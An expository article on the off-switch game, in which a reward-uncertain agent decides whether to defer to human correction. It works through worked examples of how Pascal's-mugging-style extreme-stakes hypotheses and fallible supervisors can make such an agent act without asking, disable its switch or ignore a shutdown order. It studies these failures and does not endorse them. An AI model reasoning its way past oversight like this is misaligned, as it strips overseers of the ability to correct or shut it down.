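# Deference to human correction by reward-uncertain agents with extreme-stakes hypotheses

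## The off-switch game and the argument that uncertainty makes an agent defer

An AI system defers to human correction if it submits its plans to a person and abides by the answer, even when the answer is to switch the system off. Such deference is hard to secure because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. Stuart Russell's group of computer scientists at Berkeley has proposed building the system to serve human preferences while leaving it unsure what those preferences are. A person's veto then gives the system information about those preferences, so the system has a reason to permit vetoes.

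In Russell's illustration, Alice's software assistant, Rob, is considering whether to book her an expensive hotel room. On balance Rob expects her to be pleased, though she may well resent the bill. Rob can book the room, drop the idea, or propose it and wait for her answer. Most people would want Rob to ask. It is less clear that Rob still has a reason to ask when it is almost certain that she would agree, and even less clear when it gives a very small probability to a hypothesis under which an enormous amount depends on the booking. That last case is far-fetched for a hotel room, but an agent that handled larger affairs could actually face it. Whether the argument that uncertainty makes an agent defer still holds there depends on the details of the argument.

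### Utility, probability and expected value

Decision theory represents how good an outcome is for someone by a number, its *utility*. An agent usually cannot tell which outcome an act will bring, so it assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the world. Its probabilities before it sees a piece of evidence are its *prior*, and its probabilities afterwards are its *posterior*. The standard way to update is *conditionalization*, which sets the new probability of a hypothesis to the old probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true, divided by the old probability of the evidence. Suppose Rob thinks it 30% likely that Alice is travelling on business, 40% likely that she will pack a suit, and 24% likely that both are true. If he sees her pack a suit, he should raise his probability that she is travelling on business from 30% to 24/40, or 60%.

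The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of its utilities under the various hypotheses, each multiplied by the probability of that hypothesis. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* uses the example of a bet that wins a dollar if a horse wins its race and loses a dollar otherwise. If the horse wins with probability p, the bet is worth 2p − 1 dollars in expectation, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes it whenever p is above one half. Because only the product of probability and utility enters the sum, a one-in-a-million chance of losing ten million units of utility counts the same as a certain loss of ten.

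### The game and its solution

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, boiled the problem down to one move by a robot and at most one by a human. The robot has some action in mind. Write U for the value of that action to the human, measured against the robot's being off, which counts as 0. The robot's payoff is the human's payoff, so it has no interests that compete with hers. What it lacks is knowledge of U, for which it has only probabilities. The human knows U, although she could not have written her preferences down for the robot beforehand. The payoffs are these:

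| Robot's move | If the human would allow the action | If the human would veto it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait (defer) | U | 0 |

The top row covers any way of bypassing human oversight, such as disabling the off switch. Letting the robot decide whether the human can stop it may seem odd. Hadfield-Menell told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, that the aim was to understand a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the model had to include an option without oversight.

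Suppose that the human is perfectly rational, so she allows the action when U is zero or more and vetoes it when U is negative. Let the *expected gain*, G, be the probability-weighted sum of U over the cases where U is positive. Let the *expected harm*, H, be the probability-weighted sum of the size of U over the cases where U is negative. Acting at once is worth G − H, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth G, because the human vetoes exactly the cases that contribute to H.

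So deferring beats acting by G − (G − H) = H, and it beats switching off by G. The robot's incentive to defer is its margin over whichever of those alternatives is better, and that is the smaller of the two margins:

incentive to defer = G − max(G − H, 0) = min(G, H)

For a robot that would otherwise have gone ahead, the gain from deferring is the expected harm that a human veto prevents. For a robot that would otherwise have shut down, the gain is the expected good that it would have passed up. Neither gain can be negative, so deferring to a rational human is never worse than the best alternative, which is the first half of Theorem 1 in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. By the second half, deferring is strictly better than either alternative if the robot gives some positive probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero, because both gains are then positive.

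*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through Russell's numerical version of the hotel example. Rob's uncertainty about U is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking outright is worth the midpoint, 10. Alice would approve with probability 0.6, and in those cases the room is worth 30 to her on average. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is G. The bad cases have probability 0.4 and an average of −20, so H is 0.4 × 20 = 8. G − H equals 10, the value of booking outright, and Rob's incentive to ask is 18 − 10 = 8, which equals H.

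Neth then shifts the range to −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the room. Booking is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so deferring is still better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the argument holds even for a robot that is highly confident in its plan, which is correct if the human is perfectly rational. But the incentive to defer has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, and a very slight disadvantage to asking would eliminate it.

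If the human never errs, deferring does at least as well as any other move for every possible value of U, not just on average. When U is positive, deferring yields U, the same as acting. When U is negative, deferring yields 0, the same as switching off. This holds whatever probabilities the robot assigns to the values of U and however extreme those values are. The probabilities affect only how much the robot gains on average by deferring.

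### What the uncertainty contributes

A robot has a reason to defer only if it is unsure of the sign of U, meaning whether the action is better or worse than doing nothing. If Rob's range for U ran from 10 to 1,000, Rob would be much less sure how much Alice would like the room than in either example above, but it would have no incentive to ask, since H would be zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the incentive for bell-shaped (Gaussian) beliefs, which always leave some probability on both sides of zero. For these beliefs, the incentive grows as the belief spreads out and shrinks as the average moves away from zero in either direction. Even a robot that knew the human's preferences perfectly could have a reason to defer, because it might lack some fact that she has and be about to do something she knows to be disastrous.

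A conventional agent has no such doubt, because it treats its objective as given. If Rob is certain that the booking is worth exactly 10, then G is 10, H is 0, and the smaller of the two is 0. With a perfectly rational Alice, Rob is indifferent between asking and booking, because she would say yes anyway. If there is any chance that she would say no by mistake, asking is worth less than 10, while booking is still worth 10. More generally, for a robot that puts all its probability on a single value of U, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational (Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper).

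Sometimes a machine is right not to let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The worry is that a machine will treat competent adults the same way because its designers made it certain of its objective. Russell remarks that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a robot ordered to fetch coffee has a reason to resist the switch even without a survival instinct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same pattern in a model where the human communicates her preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from the signal it receives. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

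The off-switch results, including that "only if", concern an agent whose sole aim is the human's good. A designer could instead write a reward for shutting down into the objective, and the agent would then have an incentive to shut down even without uncertainty.

Uncertainty alone is not enough, either. Suppose Alice answered by tossing a coin. Asking would then be worth half of 10, and Rob should book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never does better by exposing itself to a veto that arrives with a fixed probability, regardless of U, than by taking the better of acting and switching off. A human veto is worth having because it tends to come when the action is bad. They also note the standard result that, in planning under uncertainty, an agent that can learn nothing more about its objective behaves exactly as it would if the objective were the average of the possibilities.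 An agent could therefore be very unsure what people want and still have no use for an off switch, if it expected to learn nothing from the people who might press it.

An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but making it too uncertain leaves it of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a noisy reading of a customer's preferences, and varied how much uncertainty the designer leaves in the robot's beliefs. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Beyond that point, more uncertainty increased its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose among.

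### Learning an answer and abiding by it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present their theorem as the counterpart of I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent never expects to lose by collecting free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof compares an agent that decides now with one that hears the answer first. The first must pick a single act without knowing the answer, while the second can pick a different act for each answer. Since the second could still pick the same act regardless of the answer, it cannot expect to do worse, and it expects to do better if some answer would change its choice. In the first hotel example, deciding now gets Rob an average of 10. If Rob hears Alice first, it books after a yes, for an average of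 30, and does nothing after a no, when booking would have averaged −20. Its overall average is then 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. The difference, 8, is the *value of information*, and it equals min(G, H). This gain is only in expectation. Ahmed and Salow point out that a tip can mislead and leave someone who listens to it worse off.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility, as formulated by Leonard Savage in 1954. It is certain that it will conditionalize on whatever it learns and then choose the best act by its new probabilities. Learning is free, and it does not change the facts on which the decision depends or the acts available afterwards. Skyrms illustrates a violation of this last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry.

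Neth doubts that real AI agents would meet these conditions. Some alternatives to expected utility theory let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent will sometimes avoid information because it might mislead. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general. An agent that assigns any nonzero probability to updating incorrectly should reject free information in some situations. A sophisticated agent would plausibly assign such a probability, because it would know that it is a physical machine.

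The force of Neth's objections depends on what happens after Alice answers. If Rob hears her answer and then decides for itself, the premises of Good's theorem matter and the objections apply. If her answer takes effect automatically, Rob has no updating to do. Deferring to a perfectly rational Alice is then at least as good as the alternatives in every case, which can appeal even to an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility. Neth acknowledges in a note that aversion to information is a problem only when Rob keeps the final choice.

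With a perfect human, these two arrangements are equivalent, because an agent that shares the human's aims never wants to go against a veto that is certain to be right. Neth separates them by giving Alice's answer a small probability of being misleading, whichever way her preference goes. If the range is still −10 to 90 and that probability is 2%, Rob should conclude from a no that Alice dislikes the room with a probability of about 84%. But her average dislike is only 5, while her average liking is 45, so booking against her word is still worth about 2.8. A Rob that is free to choose after hearing her answer therefore books the room whatever she says, and expects 40. A Rob that has to abide by her answer expects about 39.7.

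In that example, listening left Rob's expected utility unchanged, as Good's theorem allows, but abiding by the answer lowered it by about 0.3. The theorem does not apply to abiding because it requires that the agent keep all its options after it learns the answer, and an agent that defers gives up the option of going ahead after a no. The value of information therefore supports asking people what they want, but does not in general support doing what they answer. An agent can satisfy Good's theorem without deferring if it consults everyone and then does what it thinks best.

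### Deference, obedience and corrigibility

AI safety papers use several terms for accepting correction, and the terms differ in meaning. *Deference* means leaving a decision to a human. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a system may do this even when it believes that it understands better what is right. *Obedience* means doing what a human has ordered, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures it as the probability that the robot follows the order. *Corrigibility* is a broader disposition. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes a 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, which includes tolerating or assisting attempts to alter the system or turn it off, not manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repairing or reporting broken safety measures, and preserving the programmers' power to correct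 the system and any system it creates.

The agent in the off-switch game defers only conditionally. It weighs how informative the human's veto is against how sure it is of its plan, and accepts the veto if that comparison favours the human. In his interview with Hadfield-Menell, Filan called this deference "calculated" and said it made him nervous, because the agent might be wrong about what people want or how their behaviour relates to what they want, and some mistakes do not allow a second try. Hadfield-Menell replied that the right kind of deference depends on how well the designers have identified the considerations that matter. Calculated deference gets better results when they have done this well, but he thought that the agent should simply defer, at least for a long initial period, when they may have left things out.

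Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their model, which is that the human at the switch is the only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself whether to act or shut down. It might gain from this if the human sometimes errs, but not if the human is always right and consulting them has no downside.

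## What an extreme-stakes hypothesis is and how it enters a posterior

In the hotel examples U never went below −40 or above 90, so a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million could not have made a noticeable difference. An agent with larger responsibilities may have to consider outcomes that are millions of times better or worse than the usual ones. Suppose an agent manages the crops of a whole region and is deciding whether to spray a new pesticide. It is almost certain that spraying would do slight harm, with U at −10. But it gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that spraying would stop a blight and avert a famine, with U at a billion. The expected value of spraying is then:

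0.999999 × (−10) + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ ≈ −10 + 1,000 = 990

If the agent maximises expected value and can only spray or do nothing, it sprays, even though it is almost certain that spraying will do harm. In the terms of the off-switch game, G is 1,000 and H is about 10, and all of G comes from the one-in-a-million hypothesis. An *extreme-stakes hypothesis* has a very low probability but so much value at stake that it can decide an expected-value comparison. If averting the famine were worth only a million, the hypothesis would add 1 to the sum and the agent would not spray. If the hypothesis were instead that spraying would cause a famine, the same thousand units would go into H.

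U is the value of the action minus the value of the agent being off, so it also depends on what happens when the agent is off. Suppose the agent also runs the region's dams, and under some hypothesis switching it off would cause a flood with a value of −10⁹. Under that hypothesis, even a plan worth only 10 has a U of 10 − (−10⁹), or slightly more than a billion. A catastrophe caused by switching the agent off therefore raises U as much as an equally large benefit from the plan would. A catastrophe that would happen whether the agent acts or is off cancels out in the subtraction.

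### Pascal's mugging

The best-known example of an extreme-stakes hypothesis began as a puzzle about AI. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a compact notation for huge numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) 7.6 trillion layers high, and the stranger's number has four arrows. However sceptical the victim is, any probability a person would naturally write down is far too large to offset such a number.

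The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven justifies believing in God. Yudkowsky thought the wager was easy to answer, because there are many possible gods with conflicting demands, and one can argue that their infinite rewards cancel out. With finite stakes, the probabilities would have to balance exactly for the outcomes to cancel. A commenter on the post suggested that they do, since refusing to pay might save the people just as easily as kill them. Another replied that people keep their word more often than they would by chance, and that even a slight difference in probability upsets the balance. A person would dismiss the stranger's threat, but a program that calculates expected utilities would not unless someone designed it to. Yudkowsky did not know how to do that and left the problem open.

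*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values happy days in proportion to their number, without limit. He allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger would come back tomorrow with ten times the money. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers the probability because he doubts that the man has so much. This defence works as long as the probability falls at least as fast as the offer rises. It fails once Pascal commits to a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

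The problem can arise without magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act affects the fate of humanity. The problem can also arise without a mugger, since an agent that generates its own hypotheses can come up with an extreme-stakes hypothesis unprompted.

### Fanaticism

A decision rule is *fanatical* if it lets hypotheses of arbitrarily low probability decide what the agent does. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) made this precise in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* for an agent unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gives every action a number, its *choiceworthiness*, and the agent gives each theory a probability, or *credence*. The most influential rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, weights each action's numbers by the credences, adds them up, and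 chooses the action with the highest total.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule for ranking actions k-fanatical if, for any theories and actions, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that dominate the original ones. The added theories dominate if the rule ranks the actions exactly as it would if they were the only theories, and the original theories alone would have produced a different ranking. A rule is *Pascalian* if it is k-fanatical for every k, however small. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian, since an added theory can always dominate if it makes the differences in choiceworthiness between the actions large enough.

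In their example, a firefighting robot has time for only one of two rooms. A person lies collapsed in the right room, and there is an even chance that four people are behind the closed door of the left room. The robot gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory, under which the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. It gives 1% to a deontological theory, under which it has a strict duty to save the person it can see, and the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The weighted sums are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot chooses the right room, even though the theory it considers 99% likely favors the left.

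*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that a chance ε of V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. Maximising expected value implies this whenever value is unbounded, because one can choose a V larger than v/ε. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) adds a negative counterpart: for any certain loss, a tiny probability of a large enough loss is worse. An agent that is fanatical in both directions is open to extreme hypotheses in both G and H.

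### Whether to accept fanaticism

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson suspects this is the most persuasive objection, but he does not trust the intuition behind it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million.

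The positive case starts from trades that look obviously good. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 10⁻²¹. Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first must deny either that one of the swaps was an improvement or that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *timid* if, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Their *reckless* theories are nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanatical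 ones.

Wilkinson argues that refusing one of the swaps has worse consequences than it may seem to. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism, so they consider a tiny chance of V no better than some modest sure gain, however large V is. The total value of the world also includes things that nobody can now affect, such as how well life went in the Bronze Age cities of the Indus Valley, and this person may be very unsure how much value those things add. If their uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, then adding this unknown amount to both options makes the gamble at least as likely as the sure gain to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. By *stochastic dominance*, a principle that few decision theorists dispute, the gamble is then better. Yet the person also knows that if they learned the exact amount by studying archaeology, they would no longer think the gamble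 better, whatever the amount turned out to be. (This assumes that adding the same known amount to both options never changes their ranking.) Wilkinson finds it more absurd to prefer the gamble while knowing this than to accept fanaticism.

Russell replies that the general principles behind arguments of this kind are inconsistent with fanaticism. One of them is *separability*, which says that if one option is better than another, it remains better when the same distant, unaffected prospect is added to both. In lottery W, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and 2 happy lives are created if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each creates one life fewer in every case (1, 3, 7, and so on). W is better than both X and Y, so separability implies that two copies of W, one here and one in a distant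 galaxy, are better than X here and Y there.

Russell then makes the outcomes of X and Y depend on W and one extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. Each still has the right probabilities, but together they always create twice as many lives as W. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than something that equals them in every case, which is a contradiction. The lottery requires an endless supply of ever larger goods, which fanaticism guarantees.

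Russell shows that restricted versions of the same principles, with stronger supporting assumptions, do favour fanaticism, but professes not to know whether it is true. The dispute is open, and both sides have to accept something very strange. A narrower point is undisputed and matters more for the design of agents. An agent that maximises expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent that applies expected utility theory to its own doubts about how to value risky prospects must be reckless if it gives any credence to recklessness, so being unsure about fanaticism does not help such an agent avoid it.

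### Simplicity priors and unbounded utility

An agent open to extreme-stakes hypotheses must assign them some probability, and a prior can do this without anyone intending it. Ray Solomonoff's *universal prior* treats hypotheses as computer programs and gives shorter ones more probability, with each additional bit of length roughly halving it. The prior is attractive because it assumes so little. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) gives Solomonoff's central result, that the prior's predictions converge rapidly to the true probabilities if those are computable. But a short program can describe a vast number. Adding a fourth arrow after the third in the mugger's threat takes only a few more bits, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger one.

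De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that under broad conditions the stakes win this race. In his model, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, and now considers a new one. The proof needs three conditions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits its observations.
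- Each of these functions has a positive probability, no smaller than a lower bound that a computer could calculate.
- The utility function is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of any untried input then fails to converge. In a numbered list of all programs, let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for that input. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. From each program, de Blanc builds a hypothesis that reproduces all the observations so far but assigns to the untried input an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. The probabilities of these hypotheses have a computable lower bound, so they cannot shrink as fast as B grows. Probability times utility therefore has an absolute value of at least 1 infinitely often, and a sum with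 infinitely many such terms does not converge. A computable utility function thus has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and compares whole policies. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, expected utility is always undefined. In the off-switch game, G and H may both be infinite, which would leave G − H, the value of acting at once, undefined.

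The 2009 theorem assumes that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. An agent that serves a human's good would not have such a utility function, so the theorem does not cover it directly, though he thinks the argument may extend to some other utility functions. He says one could also give up the computable utility function or consider fewer hypotheses, and suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest option. A real agent would consider only finitely many hypotheses, so its sums would be finite, but the largest term could still dominate a sum, as the pesticide example shows.

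### The choice of a scale

Stakes can also look extreme because of the units used to express them. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so the choice of scale is harmless when there is only one utility function. But an agent that is unsure which utility function a person has must average over several, so it must decide how much a unit on one scale is worth on another. The off-switch game assigns being off a utility of 0 in every function, which fixes the zero point but not the unit.

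The firefighting robot's decision can depend on this. If we divide all the deontological scores by 10,000, the left room gets −1 and the right room −0.1. The theory still ranks the right room higher, and the ratio between the scores is the same. But the weighted sums are now −1.00 for the left room and about −1.98 for the right, so the robot goes left. The change of unit alone has reversed its decision, since its credences and both theories' rankings are unchanged.

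Szabo and colleagues assume that all the theories share one scale, as maximising expected choiceworthiness requires. They also argue that the differences in stakes can't simply be normalised away, because some moral views really do place far more at stake than others. One of their examples is the prohibition of torture in international law, which holds whatever the consequences. Their argument seems right, but it leaves a designer with a difficult choice. Putting every hypothesis on a scale of the same length removes the extreme stakes, including any that are genuine, while leaving the scales as they are may let an arbitrary choice of unit determine the decision. The designer can't resolve this with data about what people prefer under each hypothesis.

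### Evidence that never tests the hypothesis

Conditionalization lowers the probability of a far-fetched hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicted the evidence worse than its rivals did on average. If it agrees with the leading view about everything the agent has observed, the evidence cannot lower its probability relative to that view. Suppose the crop agent has sprayed older pesticides for ten years without incident. That record is strong evidence against the claim that pesticides often cause famines, but almost no evidence against the claim that this new compound would cause one in a drought year. The probability of an untested hypothesis can even rise. If the evidence rules out rivals that held half of the prior probability, a hypothesis that fits the evidence perfectly goes from one in a million to at least two in a million.

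The hypotheses in de Blanc's proofs survive in the same way. He constructs each one to reproduce the agent's whole history with certainty, so by Bayes' rule it ends up at least as probable as it was at the start. An agent could learn for a very long time and become excellent at predicting everyday events, yet still give these hypotheses at least their original probability.

### Present preferences, reflective values and unknown facts

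Hypotheses about U can be about quite different things, and the differences become important once a human has a say. Suppose that the crop agent considers three reasons why spraying might be a disaster:

- *What people now prefer.* The people of the region treasure a wild bee that the pesticide would wipe out, far more than anything in the agent's data suggests. They know this about themselves and would veto the plan if the agent asked.
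- *What people would value on reflection.* Nobody in the region gives much thought to insects, but after long reflection people would come to see the deaths of trillions of them as a catastrophe. If the agent asked today, they would approve.
- *Facts that people do not know.* The pesticide would react with the soil in a way that nobody has studied and leave it barren for centuries. People already care about their soil, but they would approve the plan because they have no idea of the danger.

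U could be −10⁹ in all of these cases, but the agent would have to check each differently. It can test a hypothesis about present preferences by asking people, and can often test a factual one by experiment, such as spraying a trial plot. It is much less clear what could test a hypothesis about reflective values, other than the reflection itself. The problem of scale also depends on the kind of hypothesis. A purely factual hypothesis doesn't change people's preferences, so a single utility function covers the cases with and without the danger. Hypotheses about present preferences or reflective values involve different utility functions, so the agent has to choose a common unit before it can say that any of them has extreme stakes.

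The hypothesis that switching the agent off would cause a flood is factual. Nobody wants the flood, but the person at the switch does not know that the dams depend on the agent. The basic off-switch game rules out such ignorance by stipulating that the human knows U. That stipulation is reasonable for people's current preferences. But when U depends on values people have not yet formed or facts they have not yet learned, they can answer questions about it honestly and carefully and still be wrong.

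## How extreme-stakes hypotheses change the choice to defer

No published analysis of the off-switch game seems to include an extreme-stakes hypothesis, but the game's definitions are enough to work out how one would change an agent's choice to defer. The effect depends on how often the human makes mistakes and how much value is lost by asking.

### A perfect human and the cost of waiting

Suppose the crop agent is considering a different spray, which it thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. G and H are both 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the agent's supervisor is perfectly rational, deferring is worth 5, while spraying at once and switching off are each worth 0. Now suppose the agent also assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the hypothesis that the spray would avert a famine, with U at 10⁹. If we ignore the slight drop in the other two probabilities, this adds 1,000 to G and leaves H at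 5. Spraying at once is now worth 1,000 and deferring 1,005.

Deferring is still the best move, and it is still worth exactly 5 more than acting. A hypothesis about an enormous gain does not increase this margin, H. If averting the famine were worth a thousand times more, deferring would be worth about a million, but still 5 more than acting. As the stakes grow, the margin becomes a smaller fraction of them.

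This matters if asking has a cost. If the cost is a fixed amount, such as an hour of the supervisor's time, the agent should ask as long as the cost is below H, and the size of the possible gain makes no difference. But a delay often costs a share of the gain. A blight spreads while the agent waits for an answer, so the spray saves less of the crop. If waiting loses a fraction d of the gain, deferring is worth (1 − d)G and acting is worth G − H, so deferring is better only if

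d < H/G

In the example, H/G is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. If each day of waiting loses 1% of the gain, the agent will wait about half a day for an answer. If averting the famine is worth 10¹² instead of 10⁹, it will wait about 43 seconds. The supervisor in this example never makes a mistake, and the agent knows it.

Proportional delay makes an agent stop asking only when the extreme stakes are possible gains. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that the spray causes a famine, G is 5 and H is 1,005, so the alternative to deferring is switching off, which is worth 0. Deferring is worth (1 − d) × 5, which is more than 0 for any d below 1.

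*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the example of a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug, which would be safe but practically useless. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) If a robot takes the burden of giving feedback into account, its best policy is sometimes to act without asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) likewise treats human oversight as a limited capacity and examines when to use it. Most people would accept a robot that doesn't ask about mugs. An agent with an extreme-stakes hypothesis might keep asking about mugs but act without asking when the decision concerns a famine.

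The post also notes that a robot that shuts down loses all later chances to be useful. In its example, a game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can take an action worth −1 or one worth 1. It proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot learns that the action is bad, but it does better by staying on and proposing the other one. If the human can also answer "wait", a rational human will order a shutdown only when the robot has nothing worthwhile left to propose, so the robot again has no reason to resist. Without the "wait" option, an agent that saw a tiny chance of doing enormous good later would have a strong reason to ignore the order.

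### A human who makes mistakes

Even careful human supervisors make mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, point out that people have limited information and that an AI may know a great deal they don't. They extend the off-switch game to such cases and find that private information can lead an agent to avoid being switched off even when it shares the human's aims. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* adds that people will make more mistakes about long plans with many branches, because these are much harder to evaluate than single actions.

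Let a be the wrongful veto rate, the probability that the human stops an action that would have been good. Let b be the wrongful approval rate, the probability that she allows an action that would have been bad. When the agent defers, it gets the gain from the good actions she approves and suffers the harm from the bad ones she fails to stop. The three moves are therefore worth:

- Acting at once: G − H
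- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: (1 − a)G − bH

Deferring is better than acting if (1 − a)G − bH is greater than G − H, which simplifies to (1 − b)H > aG. It is better than switching off if (1 − a)G > bH. If we divide both conditions by H, deferring is the best move exactly when

b/(1 − a) < G/H < (1 − b)/a

The two ends of this range measure how informative the human's answers are. A veto is (1 − b)/a times as likely when the action is bad as when it is good, and this ratio is the upper end. An approval is (1 − a)/b times as likely when the action is good as when it is bad, and the lower end is 1 divided by this ratio. The value of acting minus the value of deferring is aG − (1 − b)H, which is the total expected value of the cases that the human would veto. The agent therefore prefers acting at once to deferring exactly when the plan would still look worthwhile to it after a veto. Similarly,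 it prefers switching off to deferring exactly when the plan would still look bad to it after an approval. It defers when the plan would look bad after a veto and worthwhile after an approval.

If both error rates are 1%, the agent defers when G/H is between 1/99 and 99. If both are 10%, the range shrinks to between 1/9 and 9. If a and b add up to 1 or more, the human is no more likely to approve a good action than a bad one, and no value of G/H makes deferring best. For any a above zero, the range has an upper limit, and a large enough possible gain will push G/H above it.

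Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived an equivalent expression for the value of deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had studied fallible humans only when the robot's beliefs were bell-shaped, giving almost no probability to values far from the average. Wängberg and colleagues allowed any belief and showed that five numbers determine what the robot does: the probability that U is positive, the average of U when positive and when negative, and the human's reliability in each case. (The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in one term, but the proof has the correct expression.) The result requires that the human's error rate not depend on how large the gain is among good actions, or how large the loss is among bad ones. The constant rates used here assume the same, though people may well be more careful when more is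 at stake.

In Neth's second hotel example, Rob's belief about U is uniform between −10 and 90, so G is 40.5, H is 0.5, and G/H is 81. With the same error rate ε in both directions, the upper end of the range is (1 − ε)/ε, which equals 81 when ε is 1/82, or about 1.2%. Neth also reports that Rob books without asking when the error rate is above this figure. In Russell's original version, with U between −40 and 60, G/H is 2.25, and Alice could be wrong almost 31% of the time before Rob stopped asking.

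### Adding extreme stakes to an ordinary plan

Suppose the crop agent's supervisor wrongly vetoes 1% of good plans and wrongly approves 1% of bad ones, so the agent defers when G/H is between 1/99 and 99. The plan is again the spray, worth 10 or −10 with equal probability. The table shows the agent's best move for this plan as it stands and with one or two extreme-stakes hypotheses added. Switching off is always worth 0.

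| Hypothesis added | G | H | Act at once | Defer | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.9 | Defer |
| 10⁻⁶ chance of +10⁹ | 1,005 | 5 | 1,000 | 994.9 | Act at once |
| 10⁻⁶ chance of −10⁹ | 5 | 1,005 | −1,000 | −5.1 | Switch off |
| Both | 1,005 | 1,005 | 0 | 984.9 | Defer |

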